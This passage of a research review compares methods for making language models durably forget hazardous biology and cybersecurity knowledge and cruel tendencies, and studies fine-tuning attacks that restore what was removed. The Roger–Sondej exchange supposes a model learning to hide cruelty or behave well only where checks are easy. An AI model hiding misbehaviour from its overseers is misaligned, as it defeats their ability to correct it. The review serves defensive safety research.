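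Pile-Bio overlaps little with the questions, so it is a poor choice of text both for unlearning the facts behind them and for restoring those facts by fine-tuning. An attacker who wanted the facts would look for texts closer to the questions. The score after relearning may therefore be higher than if the unlearning had used such texts, and lower than if the attack had used them.

Sondej also described newer results from a technique that removes irrelevant content from the activations before computing gradients. It was apparently an early form of the CIR method that Sondej and Yang published a few months later. Combined with a more targeted forget set, the technique reduced WMDP accuracy from 40% to 28%, with a tiny rise in retain loss and no training on the retain set. This supports his diagnosis that MUDMAN needed better selectivity and better texts, but since both changed at once, we can't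 tell from these results how much each mattered.

### The comparison with TAR

Sondej and colleagues write in the abstract that MUDMAN "outperforms the prior TAR method by 40%", and they repeat the figure in their abstract for the NeurIPS workshop. They never define it in the paper. It could mean a 40% larger increase in forget loss over the relearned baseline, or a 40% larger fall in accuracy, perhaps averaged over several experiments. These would be quite different results. If TAR had lowered accuracy by 5 points, a 40% larger fall would be 7 points. The figure can't mean 40 percentage points on WMDP-Bio, where the baseline is only 18.5 points above guessing. MUDMAN beat the adapted TAR in every case tested, but the 40% figure isn't usable without knowing what it measures.

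To get a clean comparison, Sondej and colleagues adapted TAR by rebuilding it inside their own single loop, training only the same MLP matrices as in MUDMAN, and leaving out its initial stage of scrambling representations. This omission may have weakened TAR only slightly, because nearly all of its resistance comes from the simulated attackers. The move to a single loop may even have helped TAR, since Sondej and colleagues found that a single loop worked better in their early experiments.

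The small compute budget is a bigger concern. The main Llama experiments allowed 120 passes for all of unlearning, but one simulated attack in the original TAR takes 64 fine-tuning steps, or 128 passes, so TAR as published could not have finished a single round. Sondej and colleagues gave every method the same budget, which is a fair way to find out which update rule works best within it. But the experiments don't show whether MUDMAN would still lead if both methods trained for as long as TAR's developers intended.

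Sondej and colleagues did not run RMU. The closest method they tried was a representation-breaking loss from Circuit Breakers, a 2024 method, which trains the model to make its activations on forget texts orthogonal (at right angles) to the original ones while keeping activations on retain texts unchanged. This helped a bit, but the effect did not survive fine-tuning. RMU also changes activations, which is a reason to expect it to have trouble with fine-tuning too, but the two losses differ, so this result can't replace a direct comparison.

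### How hard the attack was

Optuna tuned each method's settings against the same attack that was then used to score it. The search therefore favored whatever settings resisted a few dozen SGD updates at one learning rate. This is reasonable for ranking the methods, because each had the same chance to adapt, but it is too lenient a test of how robust the resulting models are. A real attacker chooses the optimizer, learning rate and length of training after seeing the model, and most people who fine-tune language models use an optimizer such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight.

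The attack was also short, at 60 to 150 updates, whereas TAR's developers mostly used attacks of 500 steps. Roger asked for relearning curves, which plot recovery as fine-tuning goes on, because without them a reader can't tell how much of the apparent robustness comes from stopping the attack too early. A high loss after 60 updates could mean that the model has lost an ability or that it needs 200 updates to get it back. Sondej accepted the point and promised curves in the next paper, along with disjoint-facts relearning run until recovery levels off.

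Sondej and colleagues tried one other attack, fine-tuning the unlearned models with LoRA adapters. The results were unpredictable, and they suspected that some adapters had a lucky initialization. Because the noise made methods hard to compare, they kept only SGD, which was sensible for the comparison. But an attacker can train several adapters and keep the one that works best, so the variation is part of the risk. An average over attacks would understate that risk, and the published scores don't include it.

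The paper acknowledges that its tests cover only supervised fine-tuning. It suggests adding jailbreaks and other ways of drawing out hidden abilities, and says Deeb and Roger's test would settle whether MUDMAN removes capabilities or only makes them harder to recover. For high-stakes cases where the defender doesn't know which attack is coming, Roger expected more from scrubbing the weights with random noise.

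### What did not work

Before settling on MUDMAN, Sondej and colleagues tested dozens of other components, nearly all on pythia-14m with Python as the target. Most tests covered a single idea and many did not include meta-learning, so the team warns that it may have missed useful combinations. The failures are still informative, partly because several of the ideas sound at least as plausible as masking.

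In one group of experiments, the team tried to block relearning directly by keeping the attacker's gradients near zero. They tried silencing the activations that feed the MLPs, turning each neuron's outgoing weights at right angles to the incoming gradient so that the neuron no longer affected the loss, and adjusting the first MLP matrix to shrink the gradient passing back through it. Ordinary unlearning by backpropagation worked better than all of these. This casts some doubt on the explanation that MUDMAN's choice of matrices works because switched-off neurons can't be retrained. If blocked gradients were enough for lasting unlearning, aiming for them directly should have worked better. The tests don't refute that explanation, though, since each technique may have blocked gradients imperfectly.

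Another group of experiments tested ways to edit the weights without following a gradient. Deleting the neurons that were most active on forget texts and least active on retain texts worked poorly. Deleting individual weights, ranked by the activation before the weight times the activation after it, was "dramatically better". Apparently a neuron is too coarse a unit, because it contributes to both wanted and unwanted abilities. But backpropagation located the right weights more precisely than this ranking did.

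To favor erasing an ability over drowning it out, the team tried allowing only updates that shrink weights and, separately, only updates that shrink activations. Neither worked. They point out that small weights are not a good sign of forgetting, since a freshly initialized network has plenty of large weights and no abilities.

Replacing the full adversary with a LoRA adapter usually made unlearning worse, though it was sometimes competitive and could be worth using when memory is limited. Penalizing changes in activations on retain texts did not help either, but the team measured damage by retain loss in these tests and thought a broader set of benchmarks might show an improvement.

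### Unlearning cruelty

In the progress report they posted on 27 June 2025, Sondej, Yang and Windys say they would most like to remove tendencies, such as deceptiveness, power-seeking and cruelty, rather than facts or skills. They would do this before reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some of the things it tries, because a model that never tries something cruel can't be rewarded for it.

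The paper's one experiment of this kind used BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers for safety research. The forget set contained examples about animal abuse, and the retain set contained pairs with benign answers. As before, the score was the loss on the forget set after relearning. Sondej and colleagues call the outcome a partial success. Masking helped somewhat, but meta-learning did not help at all. They suggest that cruelty may be "shallower" than the skills and knowledge in the other experiments.

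The choice of loss mattered more than masking or meta-learning. MUDMAN and its variants used the logit loss in this experiment, and switching to cross-entropy had the largest effect of any change tested. This makes the experiment a poor test of MUDMAN as a whole. The score also measures how low a probability the model assigns to certain cruel answers, which is not quite the same as whether it would behave cruelly in a new situation.

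Roger doubted that unlearning is the right tool here. He argued that if developers can recognize cruel behavior well enough to build a forget set, they can penalize it during reinforcement learning. If they can recognize it only in easy cases, the model may learn to behave well only where it is easy to check. Sondej replied that simple unlearning is nearly the same as a negative reward, so more selective updates could improve both. He conceded that the model would probably learn to hide its cruelty if unlearning ran alongside reinforcement learning that accidentally rewarded hidden cruelty, but he was more hopeful about unlearning before reinforcement learning. He had also just tried the newer, more selective technique on a tendency to make threats. It caused less damage than the baseline, but fine-tuning still brought the threats back, perhaps a little more slowly.

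## Later tests with harder attacks and other baselines

Later papers from the MUDMAN group use harder attacks but replace the weight mask rather than test it further. In their paper on Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), Sondej and Yang argue that the mask works at the wrong level because it filters each weight separately, while most of the damage comes from content that many facts share.

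### What unlearning one capital does to the others

Sondej and Yang computed the update that would unlearn "The capital of France is Paris" from Llama-3.2-1B and compared it with the updates for other sentences using cosine similarity, which is 100% for two updates in the same direction and zero for unrelated ones. The update for Madrid as the capital of Spain scored 84%. Unlearning the Paris sentence would therefore move the model largely in the direction that unlearns the Madrid one, though the score doesn't measure how much the model forgot about Madrid.

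The same fact about Paris scored only 54% in German, 48% in Spanish, 16% in Russian and 4% in Portuguese. The update is therefore more similar to the update for a different fact in the same English wording than to the update for the same fact in another language. Much of what the model unlearns is how to complete this kind of sentence. That would explain why disjoint-facts relearning works so well, because the attacker's texts contain similar sentences, and training on them repairs the shared part and restores the fact about Paris too.

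A mask on single weights separates the shared part poorly because of the way a weight update arises. For a weight matrix *W*,

$$\Delta W = \sum_t g_t\, a_t^\top$$

where $a_t$ is the activation entering the matrix at token *t* and $g_t$ is the gradient arriving at its output. Each token changes the weight in row *i* and column *j* in proportion to $g_i a_j$. An activation that many facts share therefore affects a whole column, and a shared gradient affects a whole row. Which weights in that row or column do the damage varies from fact to fact.

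Sondej and Yang compared filters by using a control fact, that Rome is the capital of Italy, to decide which parts of the Paris update to remove. They then measured how much the remaining update would damage the fact about Madrid, relative to how much it would unlearn a paraphrase of the fact about Paris. This ratio was 33% when they masked single weights and 5% when they removed whole rows and columns.

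This is the closest any follow-up paper comes to testing Disruption Masking. It covers one fact, has no relearning attack, and uses a single control sentence, whereas MUDMAN averages retain gradients over many batches. It shows how damage can get past the mask, but not how much does in a full MUDMAN run.

CIR itself uses a finer tool than deleting rows and columns. It finds the principal components of the activations, which are the directions along which they vary most across the forget texts. Before each update it removes the activations' mean direction, giving *a′*, and then the top *k* components $v_i$:

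$$a_{\text{pure}} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (a' \cdot v_i)\, v_i$$

It treats the gradients the same way. This assumes that whatever the forget texts have in common is irrelevant to any single fact in them. Sondej and Yang warn that this approach suits facts better than tendencies such as deceptiveness, because the patterns behind a tendency are often common too.

CIR was tested on Llama-3.1-8B against a disjoint-facts relearning attack lasting 100 epochs (passes through the attacker's data). On WMDP-Bio, it lowered accuracy after the attack by 80 times as much as the better of two baselines, Circuit Breakers and gradient difference. Accuracy could fall only about 40 points before reaching the level of guessing, so a ratio of 80 means that the baseline lowered it by at most about half a point. The comparison included neither MUDMAN nor RMU.

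### How much damage is too much

Sondej and Yang also attacked the models from 50 unlearning runs on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. In each run, the attack never raised accuracy above its level at the point where the retain loss first exceeded its starting value by 0.1%. Forgetting achieved by that point survived the attack, while later forgetting was usually reversible.

MUDMAN's main experiments let the retain loss rise by 0.05. If the starting loss were 2.5, a 0.1% limit would allow a rise of only 0.0025, so MUDMAN's limit would be 20 times looser. In that case, much of MUDMAN's unlearning may have happened too late to last, which would fit its small drop on WMDP-Bio. This is an inference across different methods, models and retain texts, not a measured result.

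The 0.1% threshold may also not apply generally. All 50 runs used variants of CIR, and Sondej and Yang found the figure by trial and error, choosing the loosest limit at which the pattern held. Because damage builds up during a run, late updates might also be fragile for some reason other than the damage.

### RepSelect

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, developed the idea into a method that changes the model only once:

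1. Train a LoRA adapter on the forget set for one epoch, to bring out the unwanted ability.
2. With the adapter active, add up the unlearning gradient over the whole forget set without changing the model.
3. For each MLP matrix, split this gradient by singular value decomposition, which ranks its directions by strength.
4. Weaken the strongest 512 directions, on both the activation side and the gradient side.
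5. Discard the adapter and apply the result as a single update.

On the activation side, step 4 amounts to

$$a' = a - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big(1 - \frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\Big)(a \cdot v_i)\, v_i$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the strength of direction $v_i$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest strength among the *k* directions. A direction ten times as strong as the weakest keeps a tenth of its component, whereas CIR would remove it completely.

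The tests fix several weaknesses of MUDMAN's evaluation. They use Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has 15.7 billion weights. Three datasets cover knowledge (biology, cybersecurity and facts about real people) and two cover tendencies (replies that encourage animal abuse, and sycophancy). Unlearning stops once the KL divergence between the model's predictions on WikiText and the original model's exceeds 0.01. KL divergence is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. The attacker then trains the model for ten epochs on data separate from the test items, at a learning rate that lets recovery level off in that time. The tests take the highest score the model reaches during the attack as the result.

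In all 15 combinations of model and dataset, RepSelect reduced the post-attack probability of the unwanted answer by 4 to 40 times as much as the best baseline did. For Llama on WMDP-Bio, that probability was 16.8% without unlearning, 14.8% with the best baseline and 3.8% with RepSelect, so RepSelect's reduction was 6.5 times the baseline's.

The effect was much smaller on animal abuse, where the probability per token fell by only about 13%. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi point out that this compounds over a 50-token reply, making it about a thousand times less likely. But this applies to one exact reply, and the model might still give equally cruel advice in other words.

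The next table gives more results for Llama on WMDP-Bio. One column shows how many of the correct answer's words appeared in the model's own answers after the fine-tuning attack. The other shows the probability of the correct answer under an attack that put five solved questions in the prompt. The methods were tuned separately for this attack. NPO and SimNPO adapt preference training to unlearning, and UNDIAL trains a model on adjusted versions of its own outputs.

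| Method | Word overlap after fine-tuning (%) | Answer probability with five examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 28.3 | 51.7 |
| Gradient difference | 27.3 | 39.4 |
| NPO | 25.2 | 51.1 |
| SimNPO | 28.5 | 14.8 |
| RMU | 27.9 | 29.4 |
| UNDIAL | 25.7 | 51.0 |
| RepSelect | 16.9 | 0.1 |

After fine-tuning, RMU was almost indistinguishable from no unlearning. But with the settings chosen for this attack, the limit on damage was so tight that RMU had barely unlearned anything beforehand. Its answer probability before any attack was 15.9%, against 16.0% for the original model. The result shows that RMU isn't selective enough to work within this limit, not that fine-tuning reverses its unlearning.

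Sondej, Yang and Mahdi tried an adaptive attacker who knows how RepSelect works and trains mainly in the directions it uses. This attack recovered less from RepSelect's models than ordinary fine-tuning did in all four settings tested, so knowing the defence gave the attacker no advantage. RMU did better than RepSelect in one case, animal abuse with Qwen, where the probability of a harmful reply after the adaptive attack was 4.8% for RMU and 10.2% for RepSelect.

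RepSelect also complicates the 0.1% finding. When Sondej, Yang and Mahdi loosened the KL limit from 0.003 to 0.3, the answer probability after the attack fell from 7.7% to 0.5%, so the extra forgetting survived. MMLU accuracy fell from 71.3% in the original model to 49.4% at the loosest limit, which must correspond to far more than a 0.1% rise in loss. Updates that damage the model can therefore last, even if the damage is more than a developer could accept.

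### Which directions an attacker restores

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi explain these results by where each update falls among the principal components of the forget-set activations. They took the strongest components in a middle layer of Llama and measured what share of the update within them lay in the top 50. The share was 34% for a fine-tuning attacker, 33% to 41% for the unlearning baselines and about 6% for RepSelect. They left out RMU because it changes only one layer.

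RepSelect weakens the strong directions on purpose, so its low share only confirms that the filter works. A more informative experiment restricted unlearning to one band of directions at a time. Updates in the weaker bands generally caused more unlearning, and the attack reversed less of it.

A different group found the same pattern. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, tracked activations through unlearning and relearning and found that unlearning mostly changed the dominant components. Fine-tuning often reversed more than 90% of those changes, and much less of the changes in minor components. With a simplified linear model of training, they derive the recovered share for component *k* after *T* attack steps as

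$$1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\, T)$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that component and *c* is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to recover. On this formula alone, a patient attacker still gets everything back eventually. Xiao and colleagues add that minor components differ so much from text to text that the attacker's gradients along them mostly cancel out.

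Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. They tested it with RMU and with MLP breaking, a loss designed by the team behind CIR. MLP breaking pushes each MLP's outputs towards right angles with the original ones. The attack was again disjoint-facts relearning on Llama-3.1-8B. All figures are percentages, and the MMLU scores are for the models that unlearned biology.

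| Method | MMLU | Biology, before attack | Biology, after | Cybersecurity, before attack | Cybersecurity, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 64.0 | – | 57.6 | – |
| RMU | 45.5 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU + CIR | 63.7 | 27.9 | 47.6 | 28.0 | 50.5 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 63.5 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 31.7 | 43.3 |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 64.8 | 22.1 | 29.7 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.5 | 22.8 | 26.4 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

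This fills the gap that the RepSelect tests left about RMU. When Xiao and colleagues let RMU do enough damage to bring accuracy on the unlearned topics close to guessing, the MMLU score fell by almost 20 points, and relearning still restored most of the lost accuracy on those topics. The table also confirms, from outside the group that invented CIR, that CIR with its own loss resists this attack well. The evidence for MCU is more mixed, because sharpness-aware minimization, an older technique that looks for weights where small changes matter little, did better in some combinations. When it was added to MLP breaking and CIR, cybersecurity accuracy after the attack was only 28.5%.

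Deeb and Roger's disjoint-facts relearning test is weaker for CIR, RepSelect and MCU than for older methods. It can miss hidden knowledge when a method targets directions specific to individual facts, as all three do. Their low scores show that retraining on related texts no longer brings the facts back, which is valuable in practice, but can't establish that the facts are gone.

### What remained of MUDMAN

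CIR kept MUDMAN's normalization. RepSelect kept an adversary but trained it only once, as a small adapter. Both replaced the weight mask with a filter on directions.

Removing RepSelect's adapter made no difference on the biology and cybersecurity questions, but eliminated 14% to 66% of the benefit on the other three datasets. MUDMAN's experiments showed the reverse pattern, with the adversary helping on WMDP-Bio but not on cruelty. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi suggest that a model's hazardous knowledge shows up by default, while its harmful tendencies stay suppressed until something brings them out. That fits the idea that an adversary reactivates dormant circuits, but doesn't explain why the adversary helped MUDMAN on WMDP-Bio. Perhaps repeated unlearning makes knowledge dormant along the way, and RepSelect avoids this by finishing in one update.

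The version of RepSelect that its authors now recommend also brings back the retain gradient, which MUDMAN used for its mask. It takes the directions to weaken from the retain set and divides by the square of their strengths. This approximates

$$\Delta W \propto \Sigma_g^{-1}\, \nabla_W L\; \Sigma_a^{-1}$$

where *L* is the unlearning loss, and $\Sigma_a$ and $\Sigma_g$ describe how activations and output gradients vary on retain texts. Under a standard approximation, this update unlearns the most for a given amount of damage once curvature counts. Disruption Masking considers only the slope of the retain loss. In one comparison, on facts about real people with Qwen, taking the directions from the retain set instead of the forget set lowered the answer probability after relearning from 37.5% to 23.8%. The main results above come from the earlier version.

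These results do not show whether MUDMAN outperforms RMU. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi tested RMU after relearning but did not test MUDMAN. RepSelect outperformed RMU, but it differs too much from MUDMAN for us to conclude that MUDMAN would too.

### The case for moving the weights further

MUDMAN, CIR and RepSelect all try to disturb the model as little as possible, but Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Dormant to Deleted* that lasting removal requires moving the weights far from the original model. They worked with image classifiers small enough to retrain without the forgotten images. The retrained classifiers gave them an exact standard for comparison, which the language-model tests above lack.

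In their main experiment, the forget set was 500 unusual pictures of airplanes. Several unlearning methods reduced accuracy on these pictures to about 50%, close to that of a model that had never trained on them. Fine-tuning on the retain set, which contained none of these pictures, then brought the unlearned models' accuracy back to nearly 100%. The model that had never trained on the pictures stayed at about 50%.

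The best predictor of resistance was the straight-line (L2) distance between the original and unlearned weights. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore designed one method that adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set, and another that directly rewards distance from the original weights. Both resisted relearning much better than earlier methods. TAR added no resistance, although its developers designed it to resist relearning. This is a mild reason to doubt MUDMAN, which also relies on a simulated attacker, but forgetting particular pictures is a different task from forgetting a field of knowledge. The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images.

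Lee and colleagues applied a similar idea to language models. Their method, UNDO, starts with a model that has undergone ordinary unlearning, damages a copy of it, and trains the copy to reproduce the undamaged model's outputs. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where *N* is random noise, α sets how much of the old model to discard and β scales the noise. A larger α gives more resistance and needs more training to repair. On small models that had to forget Korean, or multiplication and division, UNDO at its strongest setting matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the compute.

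The result on hazardous knowledge was less clear. With Gemma-2-2B, UNDO made unlearning with RMU and with maximum entropy more resistant to retraining on WMDP, but it lowered MMLU by 4.88% on average, and other methods reached a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little repair training, which used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining. A developer could train for longer, but UNDO would still need far more compute than RepSelect, which takes 5 to 20 minutes per run.

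The two approaches may conflict less than they seem to. Changing a matrix along a direction affects its output in proportion to the activations in that direction, so where activations are weak, the weights can move a long way with little effect on how the model handles ordinary text. Selective methods, which avoid the dominant directions, may therefore be able to move the weights further for the same damage. Comparing how far RepSelect and the baselines move the weights at equal damage would test this.
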